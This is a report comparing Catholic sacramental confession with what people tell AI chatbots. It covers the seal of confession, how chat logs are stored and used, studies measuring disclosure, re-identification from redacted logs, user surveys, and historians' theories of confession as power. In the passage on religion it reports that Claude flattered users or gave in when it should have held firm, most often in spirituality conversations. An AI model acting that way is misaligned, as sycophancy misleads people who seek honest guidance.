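# Intimate disclosure to AI chatbots, and the power that confession gave the Church

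## Confession and chatbot conversations: the basic facts

Chatbots are computer programs that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Two of the most popular are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. People ask them for help with letters and computer code. Many also tell them about their marriages, illnesses, debts and fears, some before telling anyone else. The company that runs the chatbot usually keeps the text of these conversations.

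For eight centuries the Catholic Church has required its members to tell their serious sins to a priest. Its lawyers wrote rules on what priests may do with what they hear, and its courts kept files on priests who broke those rules. Historians can learn from these records what people do with other people's secrets and which restraints worked. This report compares confession with chatbot conversations for that reason, though the two differ a good deal in how they work.

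### What happens in a confession

Sacramental confession is the Catholic rite in which a person (the penitent) tells their sins to a priest (the confessor), who may forgive them in God's name. Catholics also call it penance or reconciliation.

According to the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, penitents should prepare for confession with an examination of conscience, reviewing their conduct in the light of the Bible. Catholic teaching distinguishes mortal sins, which are grave wrongs committed knowingly and freely, from venial sins, which are everyday faults. Penitents must tell the priest every mortal sin they can remember, including wishes that nobody else could have discovered, such as coveting a neighbour's wife. The Church recommends confessing venial sins but does not require it.

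Gabrielli (2025), in *Over centuries, Catholic confession has evolved from public confession to private penance*, describes how a confession proceeds. Priest and penitent may sit face to face or on either side of a screen. The priest greets the penitent, says a prayer and sometimes reads from the Bible. The penitent then tells the sins committed since the last visit. The priest may give advice or ask questions, for instance about what kind of act the penitent means or how often it happened.

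Deliberately hiding a mortal sin invalidates the whole confession, though forgetting a sin does no harm. The Holy See explains this with a comparison that goes back to Saint Jerome, who died in 420. If a sick man is too ashamed to show the doctor his wound, "the medicine cannot heal what it does not know". Churchmen used this comparison between confessor and doctor to argue for telling everything, and it turns up again in arguments about chatbots.

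Next the priest proposes a penance, usually a prayer, a charitable act or self-denial. The penitent may also have to repair the damage, for example by returning stolen goods or restoring the good name of someone they slandered. The penitent says a prayer of sorrow, and the priest gives absolution, the declaration that the sins are forgiven.

A priest can also withhold absolution. The penitent must be sorry and resolve not to sin again, so a man who plans to return to his mistress that evening does not qualify. The Council of Trent, the sixteenth-century assembly that answered the Protestant Reformation, described the priest's role in this decision as that of a judge. With narrow exceptions, Catholics who are aware of a mortal sin may not receive Communion, the central act of Catholic worship, until a priest has absolved them. Even if the priest refuses absolution, he must keep everything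 the penitent admitted secret, as the Apostolic Penitentiary (2019), the Vatican tribunal for matters of conscience, confirmed.

### From public to private penance

Early Christians dealt with grave sins publicly. Gabrielli describes penitents who stayed outside church gatherings, lay face down on the ground to show their repentance, and then confessed in public. A person could usually do this only once in a lifetime. According to a history in the National Catholic Reporter, some had to stand on the church steps and ask passers-by for prayers, while others could come in but had to stay at the back or leave before the Bible readings. They fasted and prayed, sometimes for years, until the bishop took them back. The evidence for these centuries is patchy, and some penitents probably confessed to the bishop in private even then, though everyone could still see who was doing penance.

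A different practice developed in Ireland. Irish missionaries brought it to continental Europe in the seventh century, according to CatholiCity's *The Sacrament*, a simplified edition of the Catechism. Penitents confessed secretly to a priest, did a shorter penance, and could return as often as necessary, for minor sins as well as serious ones. Priests used handbooks that listed a penance for each offence. At first, penitents completed their penance before returning for absolution, whereas in today's rite absolution comes first.

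The change from public to private penance spared people embarrassment, but it also gave priests more knowledge of their parishioners. Under public penance, a whole congregation learned, on a single occasion, that a neighbour had done something grave. In private confession only the priest was told, but he heard much more, including minor faults, relapses and wishes that had led to nothing. He also went on living in the same parish as the people who had confessed to him.

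In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops in Rome, made it church law that every Catholic who had reached the age of discretion must confess privately to a priest at least once a year. The priest had to keep what he heard secret, on pain of severe punishment. This absolute duty of secrecy is called the seal of confession. Both duties still stand, though the yearly one now applies only to serious sins. The wooden confessional came later. Religion News Service describes its main element as a screen or veil between the priest and the person kneeling beside him, to which builders later added curtains or doors. In a small parish, the priest could still recognize a person's voice through the screen.

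### The internal and external forum

The seal is part of a wider division in Church government between two forums, a word used here in its old Latin sense of a place of judgment. The internal forum covers matters of conscience, which the Church deals with in secret. The external forum covers public government and discipline, such as trials, appointments and penalties. The same act can come up in both. A priest who has stolen from the parish may confess the theft to another priest, and the bishop may also put him on trial for it, but the bishop has to prove the case from the account books and cannot call the confessor as a witness.

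The Apostolic Penitentiary places spiritual direction, as well as confession, in the internal forum. In spiritual direction, a believer talks regularly with a guide, who may be a priest or a layperson, about how to live. The believer opens up freely to get support and guidance, and the guide does not absolve sins. Much of what people do with a chatbot is closer to this than to confession, because the conversations cover many subjects, continue for months and end in advice. The secrecy of spiritual direction is strong, but the Penitentiary describes it as only analogous to the seal of confession and bases it on the believer's right to privacy. It says the seal comes directly from God, and that not even the penitent can release the priest from it afterwards.

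Two rules show how the division works. When the heads of a seminary, a college for training priests, decide whether to ordain a student or send him away, they may not ask the opinion of his confessor or spiritual director. Since 2007, a Vatican instruction has also barred the people who run inquiries into candidates for sainthood from taking testimony from the candidates' confessors or spiritual directors. In both cases, someone inside the Church has information that the decision-makers would like to have, but the Church forbids them to ask for it. This goes further than keeping secrets from outsiders, which most organisations try to do.

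### A chatbot conversation as a record

A confession normally leaves nothing on paper. A conversation with a chatbot is a written record from the first message.

When a user types something, the app sends the text over the internet to the company's computers, its servers. There the language model, the program that produces the replies, processes the new message together with everything earlier in the same conversation. The server sends the reply back to the user's screen. The company stores both sides of the exchange against the user's account, which is why a person can open the same conversation weeks later on a different phone. This stored text is the chat log. The account usually carries an email address and, for paying customers, payment details, so the log has a name on it or something close to one. (It is possible to run a chatbot entirely on one's own computer, in which case the text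 need not go anywhere. The mass-market apps do not work that way.)

The model keeps nothing between replies. It can follow a conversation only because the company's software feeds it the earlier text again each time, up to a limit called the context window. A new conversation would therefore start with none of the earlier text, so several companies have added a "memory" feature. The software saves short notes about the user, or searches the user's older conversations for passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the text the model processes before it answers. A woman who mentioned a miscarriage in March may get a reply in June that takes account of it, although she has not brought it up again.

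A chatbot's memory makes its answers more useful, but it also gathers a person's disclosures in one place. Jeff Pennington, who answered questions on privacy for Psychiatric Times (2025), recommends using several chatbot services so that no single company can learn everything about a user. Pennington concedes that chatbots use context when they answer; a user who splits up that context presumably gets poorer advice. According to an opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) a week later, a secret typed into a chatbot becomes proprietary data that the company owns. Lawyers might dispute the claim of ownership, but the company does hold a copy, and what happens to that copy depends on the company's policies, its security and the courts.

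A few firms hold most of these records, whereas a parish priest hears the confessions of his own parish and can store them only in his memory. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two figures can't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. Neither measures how many users confide anything. Rijo also cites the research firm Comscore, which estimated that of the messages Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, half went to ChatGPT and 30% to Gemini. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins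 of error, but by this rough estimate the two companies received about four in every five of those messages.

### Who has compared the two

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that people's conversations with AI may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". He argued that society gives special protection to what people tell a doctor or a lawyer, and that the same protection should apply to AI. According to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, he has made this argument repeatedly, citing therapists as well.

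OpenAI has an interest in this, since such a rule would spare it from handing its customers' conversations to courts, but the point may still be right. A legal privilege keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence. It would stop a court from demanding the text, but would not by itself stop the company from using it. Altman wrote that OpenAI was developing security features to keep data private even from its own employees, though this is a company's promise about its own conduct. He also listed exceptions. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, might go to human reviewers.

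Those exceptions make a chatbot's confidentiality closer to a doctor's than to a priest's, even by the Church's own standards. The Apostolic Penitentiary distinguishes the seal of confession, which has no exceptions, from professional secrets, which a person may reveal when silence would cause very grave harm that only revealing the truth can prevent.

In *Chatbot confessions*, an opinion piece in DT Next, the historian Nils Gilman argues that the law protects conversations with lawyers, doctors and priests because these relationships do some good that depends on candour. He wants a new legal privilege for conversations with AI for the same reason.

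American lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a confidant. The legal scholars Roth and Wexler (2026) report that the judge in a recent federal case, *Heppner*, rejected a claim of lawyer-client privilege for a litigant's exchanges with a chatbot because the privilege covers only communications with a lawyer or at a lawyer's direction. The other side mainly argues that Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic, is simply a tool, like a notepad or Google Docs, and that people do not lose their privacy by writing notes. The notepad comparison fits the way some people use chatbots to sort out their thoughts, but a notepad does not reply with advice, and a paper one stays with its owner.

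The priest and theologian Thomas Rausch objected to comparing chatbot conversations with confession in USA Today's *Confession to a Computer*, in response to an installation known as "AI Jesus". He pointed out that under Church law only a priest may hear a confession, and concluded that AI has nothing to do with the sacrament. Margarita Guillory left the question more open, telling BU Today that whether confessing to a chatbot is the same as confessing to a priest is a matter of authenticity, and that it becomes a matter of authority once such systems operate in religious settings.

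Rausch is surely right that no chatbot can absolve anyone in the eyes of the Church, and few users imagine that one does. But a priest's power over his penitents always came partly from knowing things that could ruin them. He also advised them after hearing them list their weaknesses, and they would be back within the year. A company that runs a chatbot has a written record of similarly damaging information, and its chatbot gives advice. However, the company has no power to refuse forgiveness, and no law obliges anyone to tell it anything.

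The protections need the same item-by-item comparison. The confessor had an absolute duty of silence. He was forbidden to use a confession in a way that harmed the penitent, even if nobody would find out, and a barrier separated him from those who governed. The question is which of the confessor's powers the companies now have, and which of the penitent's protections, if any, chatbot users have.

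## Chat logs and surveys: what people tell chatbots

In chatbot companies' own counts, intimate conversations make up a small share of the total. Academic researchers who studied complete chat histories donated by volunteers found personal information in a fifth to a third of all messages. Much of the gap between these figures comes from how each team counted.

### What the companies count

In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied 1.58 million messages drawn at random from over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of their work. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reported that only 1.9% of the messages were about relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's researchers called this use "fairly small" and, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, contrasted it with other research that had ranked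 therapy among the main uses of chatbots.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorted messages by what the user wanted. It put 49% under "asking", 40% under "doing", such as drafting a text, and 11% under "expressing", which covers personal reflection but also exploration and play.

These figures may already be too low. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported newer OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations, in which the share of work messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. But personal use includes recipes and holiday plans, so it can grow without people sharing secrets at a matching rate.

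*It's About Time*, a study by Microsoft researchers (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Copilot, from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour and in every month, and users wanted advice about it as well as information. GeekWire (2025) reports that work and technical questions dominated on desktop computers during business hours, and that the study excluded business and school accounts. People may use the two devices differently partly because a phone is usually more private than an office computer.

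The most detailed of these studies, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% of those were requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some people told Claude they had come to it because they could not get or afford a professional. Only 22% mentioned any other source of support, such as family or a doctor, though others may have had one and not mentioned it.

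Anthropic counted a conversation only if the user asked what they themselves should do, as in "Should I…?". The 6% figure therefore measures requests for guidance and leaves out other disclosures, such as a man describing his symptoms and asking what they might mean, or a woman writing about her father's drinking without asking for advice.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these counts, because the companies hold the conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR study summaries of its data, grouped into clusters of similar conversations. Anthropic made the final decision on what to share, and it first removed or redacted clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations. Intimate conversations are also only a few per cent of the total, so removals of that size could affect a count of them.

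### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share show signs of strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap.

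The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* worked out what these percentages meant when ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week with signs of suicidal planning

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania

If the rates have stayed the same, the first figure has risen to 1.8 million and the second to 840,000, since there are now 1.2 billion weekly users. In a parish of a thousand adults, 0.15% would be one or two people.

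The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI uses software to find these conversations, and it concedes that because they are so rare, even an accurate detector may flag more people wrongly than rightly. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in a thousand users who are not suicidal. Out of a million users, it would flag about 1,000 by mistake. If it flagged 1,500 in all (0.15%), only about 500 would be suicidal, and the weekly total would be about 600,000 rather than 1.8 million. OpenAI did not publish its detector's actual error rate. The software also misses some people, and the number who write about suicide at some point in a year must be larger than the number who do so in any one week.

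Whatever the exact number, the company has a list of accounts that its software flagged. No bishop had a comparable list. Priests in many parishes must have heard people speak of killing themselves, but they could not pass the names to their superiors, and nobody could count the cases.

### Complete histories from volunteers

Company studies usually sample single messages or conversations, so they can't follow one person over time. The earliest academic work had a similar limit. Mireshghallah and colleagues' *Trust No Bot* (2024) found widespread personal disclosure in public collections of chats. The best known, WildChat, came from a free service whose users knew their words would be shared. Nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation.

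To get round this, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their data from OpenAI, using their right of access under European data protection law, and donate it. Half of the donors lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each had at least 100 conversations spread over 90 days or more. They supplied about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns (a turn is one message from the user plus the reply), written between December 2022 and January 2026. Most had written them before they knew that a researcher would see them.

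The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label every turn, and found personal information in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. The rate depended heavily on the subject. It was above half for conversations about mental health and 51% for those about health. But it was also above half for job applications and for drafting emails, where people paste in names, addresses and work histories because the task requires them. Much of what people disclose to chatbots is therefore clerical, and they may not feel that they are confiding in anyone when they share it.

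Karnam and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify each turn by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. Companion turns were 14% of the total, but more than 35% of them contained personal information, compared with 18% to 20% for the other roles. Role-playing and mental health were the main subjects. When people spoke to ChatGPT instead of typing, the companion share rose to 35%.

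The share of donors who revealed something personal in a given month rose from between 60% and 70% in the early months of the period to more than 90% by mid-2025. The share who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to nearly 70% a year later. Conversations with GPT-4o were a third more likely to be about health than those with an older model, GPT-3.5, and about half as likely to be about programming.

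The "at least once" figures can overstate companionship because someone who sends 100 messages in a month has 100 chances to be counted. If the labelling model wrongly marked just 1% of turns as companionship, about 63% of such users would appear to have a companion even if none of them did, and heavier use alone would push that number up each year. The average share of each donor's turns that GPT-4o labelled as companionship is a better guide. It rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025, a clear increase but a less dramatic one than the "at least once" figures show.

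Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected chat histories containing 1.24 million messages from donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. The typical donor first revealed something about 14% of the way into their history, though some did so in their first message. After that, disclosure continued at a fairly even rate, with 52% of it in the first half of the average history and 48% in the second.

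Most of what they revealed was ordinary. Jobs and education accounted for a quarter of the flagged messages, habits and lifestyle for 19%, and moods and personality for 12%. Family and relationships made up 4%, physical health 4%, sex and dating 1.7%, mental health 1.4% and criminal records 0.4%. Moods and personality accounted for 17% of the Brazilian disclosures but 5% of the Nigerian ones. One donor asked why they felt breathless every morning after drinking milk tea, and another, lying awake, wrote that "the fear is freezing me".

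### Why the counts disagree

OpenAI's 1.9% and Zaman and Garimella's 34.5% are both shares of messages, but they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI sorted each message by topic, while Zaman and Garimella looked for any personal information in messages on any topic. OpenAI's method counts a request to polish a resignation letter as a writing task, even if the letter explains that the writer is leaving to look after a dying wife.

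The two figures are closer when only intimate topics are counted. In the donated histories, family and relationships, sex and dating, and mental health together make up 7.1% of the flagged messages, or about 2.4% of all messages, which is not far from OpenAI's figure. Adding moods and personality raises the total to 6.4% of all messages. So two very different groups of users seem to write about their intimate lives at broadly similar rates, and the much larger number comes from also counting jobs, towns and daily routines.

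| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 study | messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | conversations that ask for personal guidance | about 6% |
| Karnam and colleagues | turns with any personal information | 22% |
| Karnam and colleagues | conversations with any personal information | 35% |
| Zaman and Garimella | messages with any personal information | 34.5% |
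| Karnam and colleagues | donors who revealed something in a given month, mid-2025 | over 90% |

The rate of disclosure depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition. In the study by Karnam and colleagues, it is 22% of turns, 35% of conversations and over 90% of people. The companies' small percentages would also rise if they were counted per person. The average donor in that study had been active for two years and had about 2,750 turns. If 1.9% of those messages concerned relationships or feelings, that would be 52 messages, or roughly one a fortnight, and few Catholics have ever gone to confession that often.

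For questions about power, the relevant figure is how many people have disclosed something intimate, rather than how many messages contain a disclosure. One message can be enough for blackmail, and a company can learn that a user is lonely even if most of their messages are about other things.

The way these studies chose participants could make disclosure look more or less common than it is. Karnam and colleagues excluded light users, who presumably reveal less. Both teams recruited people on websites that offer paid online tasks, and Zaman and Garimella describe their donors as younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their compatriots. Men made up about two-thirds of the people Zaman and Garimella tested and 61% of the donors to Karnam and colleagues. By contrast, users with typically feminine names accounted for over half of consumer ChatGPT use in early 2026, according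 to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). People with something serious to hide are unlikely to sell their chat history for five dollars, and anyone could delete the worst conversations first, so the donated histories probably undercount the gravest secrets.

The labelling is also rough, because a million messages are too many to read by hand and language models did it instead. Karnam and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human judges on 262 turns, and it was right about personal information 79% of the time. With about one label in five wrong, the true rate behind their 22% could in principle be anywhere from 1% to 43%, although false alarms and misses will partly cancel out. Zaman and Garimella used a looser rule, telling their model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. If a nursing student asked about the symptoms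 of syphilis for an exam, the model could count the student as a patient, so their 34.5% is best read as an upper estimate.

### What a log gives away after redaction

Companies and researchers often remove names and personal details from chat logs before sharing them. Zaman and Garimella tested how well this protects users. They took chat histories donated by 1,057 people and removed every message that their software flagged as stating the writer's own age, sex, religion, family role or ethnicity. They then had Llama-3.3-70B, a language model that anyone can download, infer each person's age group, sex and country from the remaining messages.

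They scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which combines two questions. Precision asks how many of the people the model labelled as women really were women. Recall asks how many of the real women it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1, and low precision or low recall reduces it. For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. For men, the F1 was 0.84. The researchers averaged the two scores, weighted by group size. Because there were almost twice as many men as women, the overall score for sex was 0.76.

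| Guess | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical method | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Sex | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model predicted people's country well, their sex fairly well and their age poorly. On age, it barely beat a simpler program that used word counts and writing style. When it settled on the right country or sex, it typically did so within the first 5% of a person's history.

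The country score is less alarming than it looks. The filter targeted statements such as "As an Indian", so a question about bus times in Lagos could pass through it. The researchers also ran software that recognizes place names, but only on English text, and they don't make clear whether they removed those names before the guessing began. Brazilians were identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese. Guessing someone's sex from the remaining text is harder, so success at it is better evidence that deleting personal statements does not make a log anonymous.

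The model classed 165 of the 360 women as men but only 56 of the 697 men as women, and in its explanations it often treated an interest in programming, Linux or finance as a sign that the person was a man. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. It correctly identified only 53% of the Pakistanis and 75% of the Nigerians. It named a country outside the four in the study 124 times, and in 113 of those cases it chose the United States or Britain, often because the person wrote fluent English or had technical skills.

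A wrong guess can do damage too. A priest who misunderstood a penitent could ask another question and be corrected, but users can't correct a company's software when they don't know it has filed them under the wrong sex or age group. Zaman and Garimella did not test whether anyone acts on such guesses. They looked only at basic facts about people, so their results don't establish that a model can work out an affair or a hidden illness from innocent messages.

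They also checked whether chat logs reveal more than older kinds of data, using the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian donors. ChatGPT logs were the best source for age, education and how a person had voted, though the score for voting was only 0.52. YouTube searches were better for religion, at 0.83 against 0.71, and Google searches were better for income. For such guesses, chat logs are roughly as revealing as the search histories that technology companies have held for two decades, but they add the user's own account of their troubles.

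### What users think happens to their words

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above emails and social media posts but below phone calls. They rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is neutral. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% about their finances, 27% for mental health support and 21% about personal relationships.

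Tran and colleagues built their survey on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with Helen Nissenbaum. It defines privacy as information moving only in ways that fit the setting in which a person gave it, rather than as secrecy. To judge a flow of information, one has to specify the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, which the theory calls the transmission principle. For example, a penitent tells a priest about a theft under the seal of confession. If the priest then tells the bishop, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the priest has done wrong even if the bishop never acts on it.

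To find out which of these elements matter to chatbot users, the researchers wrote short scenarios in which someone shares a user's ChatGPT conversations. They varied the recipient, the country, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had agreed, and whether anyone had removed names and other identifying details. Each participant rated 30 scenarios, which produced 9,000 ratings in total.

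Consent and the removal of identifying details affected how much people objected, but the other factors had no detectable effect. People objected about as much to a hospital receiving the data as to an insurance company or a big technology firm, and about as much to its use for mental health assessment as for advertising. This is odd if contextual integrity describes how people think, since the theory treats the recipient as central.

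Part of the explanation may be that respondents disliked every version of the scenario. Even the most careful one, with consent, anonymous data and a hospital as the recipient, scored about 41 out of 100 for appropriateness, which is below neutral. Not telling people about the collection lowered the score by only four more points. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have varied the wrong factors, and respondents probably skimmed, since each had to rate 30 nearly identical paragraphs. The results therefore don't establish that users don't care whether their employer or their doctor reads their chats.

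DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a more recent survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among self-described enthusiasts. It was 43% among parents with children at home, compared with 25% among users without children at home. DuckDuckGo promotes its own private chatbot, Duck.ai, on the same page as the survey, so it profits if people worry about other chatbots.

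The survey question is broader than the headline suggests. Someone who tells his wife about a health scare but keeps it from his mother, and then asks a chatbot about it, seems to qualify. The survey is more useful on what people know about how their conversations are handled. Of the respondents, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots use conversations for training unless the user opts out, and only 25% knew that courts and police can demand the text. The company asked about six such facts on storage, review and disclosure, and 43% of respondents were not aware of any of them.

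Written answers to open-ended questions give some idea of what people believe happens to their data. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) questioned ten computer science students at an American university. Seven were worried or unsure about what happened to their data after they pressed send. One contrasted ChatGPT with Google, whose targeted advertisements make it obvious that the company uses what it knows. She saw no such sign with ChatGPT, and said in 2025 that "it doesn't feel like your data is being used in any particular way". Another student thought that any other user could get his secrets out of ChatGPT by asking the right questions. This risk exists in a limited form, since models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data, but users can't search through everybody's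 stored chats.

A third student described typing long messages when she felt overwhelmed by her course and career prospects. She had shared fears with ChatGPT that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend".

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), the same three researchers also watched ten students do everyday tasks, such as summarizing emails or searching a lease, on a copy of ChatGPT's interface. They hid phone numbers, birth dates and social security numbers in the material and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. These appear to be the same ten people who answered the open-ended questions, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

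Eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of what they had. One left out a few details at first but later stopped bothering, and the tenth hardly used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings. In a second session, the researchers added a panel that warned users before they sent a sensitive message and offered to disguise the details. Eight students then disguised at least some of them, and five used at least one of the privacy settings. The documents were invented, so the students had less reason to protect them than they would their own, and ten computer science students do not represent the public. Still, these students had voiced worries about privacy a week or more earlier, and those worries had almost no effect on what they did while they were busy with a task.

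### Religion, and a chatbot in a confessional

Few people use general chatbots for religion, by the available counts. Religion made up 3% of the disclosures that Zaman and Garimella found, or about 1% of all messages. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 9% of the Americans had discussed religion with ChatGPT. Conversations about religion and philosophy become relatively more common on Copilot in the early hours, according to Microsoft AI's *It's About Time*.

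The replies in such conversations are often too agreeable. Anthropic's researchers used software to grade how often Claude flattered users or gave in when it should have held its ground. Claude did so in 9% of all guidance conversations but in 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate of any subject. A confessor's job included telling people they were in the wrong. Anthropic reported that its newer models did better, although it had focused its training on relationships, where there were more such replies in total.

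At least one church has put a chatbot in its confessional. The "AI Jesus" that the theologian Thomas Rausch objected to was installed in a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, in 2024. Visitors went inside the confessional and spoke to an animated face of Jesus on a screen, and a language model supplied the answers. The organizers said it was not meant as a confession and warned visitors not to disclose personal information.

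## Theories: how hearing secrets gives an institution power

Scholars have argued for more than a century about what the Church gained by hearing confessions. Some think it gained control over people's lives, while others think it mainly gave them comfort. The archives support each side on some points.

### Control or comfort

In *A History of Auricular Confession and Indulgences in the Latin Church* (1896), the American historian Henry Charles Lea made the classic case that confession was a means of control. He wrote that it had subjected the minds and consciences of generations "to the domination of fellow mortals". He worked only from original documents and Catholic authorities, hoping to be impartial.

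According to Lea, the first Christians believed that repentance, prayer and gifts to the poor were enough to win God's pardon. But their congregations shut serious offenders out of the shared meal that became Communion. Whoever decided when to let them back in gained great power, and the priest's authority to judge sins grew out of that power. Although the Pope had lost his Italian state, Lea thought this power was still growing in his own day because Catholics who went to confession could now vote.

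Catholic critics attacked Lea's scholarship. Catholic Answers' *How History Is Miswritten Part II* accuses him of grossly misreading a Latin decree about priests who helped bishops preach and hear confessions. One bad translation would not discredit a three-volume work. Lea's heavy reliance on rules and theology is a more serious problem, because these sources are much better evidence of what churchmen wanted from confession than of what they got from it.

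Tentler, in *Sin and Confession on the Eve of the Reformation* (1977), saw confession as a system of discipline that also consoled people. It existed "to cause guilt as well as cure guilt". The combination could be powerful because a priest who made a man afraid of hell also offered him the standard way to relieve that fear, which gave him a reason to come back.

A few years earlier, Thomas Tentler had called the handbooks for confessors instruments of social control. Leonard Boyle, a Dominican friar and an expert on medieval manuscripts, objected that their authors wanted to teach poorly trained priests how to care for souls. Boyle was probably right about their intentions, but a priest who has learned to ask better questions also finds out more.

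Bossy (1975), in *The Social History of Confession in the Age of the Reformation*, suggests that confession mainly helped villagers settle quarrels that threatened the peace before the Reformation, and became a matter of "interiorized discipline for the individual" only later. He quotes a joke printed in about 1515, in which a peasant confesses to stealing some of the priest's own corn and then, deeply embarrassed, to a solitary sexual sin. The priest dismisses the second sin and demands his corn back. If Bossy is right, the medieval priest was more of a go-between than a ruler, at least for ordinary people. His dating is open to question. *Tracing the Tradition of Medieval Parochial Peace-Making* argues that medieval churchmen, following Saint Augustine, had long accepted an inward willingness to forgive in place of an actual reconciliation, so they already cared about the penitent's state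 of mind.

The best evidence on whether the Church could control people's behaviour through confession comes from Milan, where the archbishops tried especially hard to do so. *Confession, Reform, and Social Practice in Counter-Reformation Lombardy* (1995), by the historian Wietse de Boer, uses the diocese's inspection reports and letters from the time of Carlo Borromeo, archbishop from 1564 to 1584, and his successors. Borromeo wanted confessors to change how people lived, so he had them refuse absolution to parishioners who would not give up activities such as dancing, games and plays. So many people went without absolution that readmitting them often became simple paperwork. Other penitents kept quiet about some of their sins or confessed to a priest they expected to be kinder. De Boer concludes that the effect on people's behaviour was "probably far more limited than was intended". Lea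 was therefore right about some bishops' aims but overestimated their success.

### Foucault and the duty to speak

The French philosopher Michel Foucault was more interested in what happens to people who have to tell their secrets than in what priests did with them. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he argued that the listener, who asks, judges and forgives, has authority over the speaker, who is obliged to confess.

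Dolezal (2023), in *Sustaining Significance of Confessional Form*, pieced together Foucault's theory of confession, which is scattered across his books and lectures. The theory rests on what Foucault called pastoral power, after the shepherd and his flock. Unlike a king, who rules a territory, a shepherd looks after people and has to know each of them. Christian pastors got this knowledge by having believers examine their own consciences and report to a spiritual guide. Early monks had to tell their guide every thought.

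Foucault believed that this duty to speak gave the listeners knowledge and changed the speakers. The listeners learned at first about individuals and later, as governments and scientists took up similar methods, about whole populations. A woman who lists her envious thoughts every month learns to watch for envy between visits without being ordered to, and she may come to see herself as an envious person.

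Krystof Dolezal looked for the same process in a Czech household survey that ran from 2015 to 2018. Interviewers asked people to place themselves on a political scale from left to right, and the organizers recorded the conversations. Dolezal argues that the interviewers coached people into giving answers that fitted the form, so that the survey partly created the political identities it reported. The example is useful because nobody was confessing a sin or seeking absolution. But it can't show how long the effect lasts, and someone who says "centre-left" to satisfy an interviewer may soon forget it.

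Historians have doubted Foucault's account. In *The Confessing Subject and the Construction of Modern Catholic Selves* (2017), Moshe Sluhovsky finds it valuable but cites the criticism, which Foucault himself conceded, that it never amounts to a coherent position. Sluhovsky adds that while the Church was promoting confession in the sixteenth century, lawyers were starting to doubt whether confessions in criminal trials were reliable. This makes it hard to believe that a single process was taking over every part of life.

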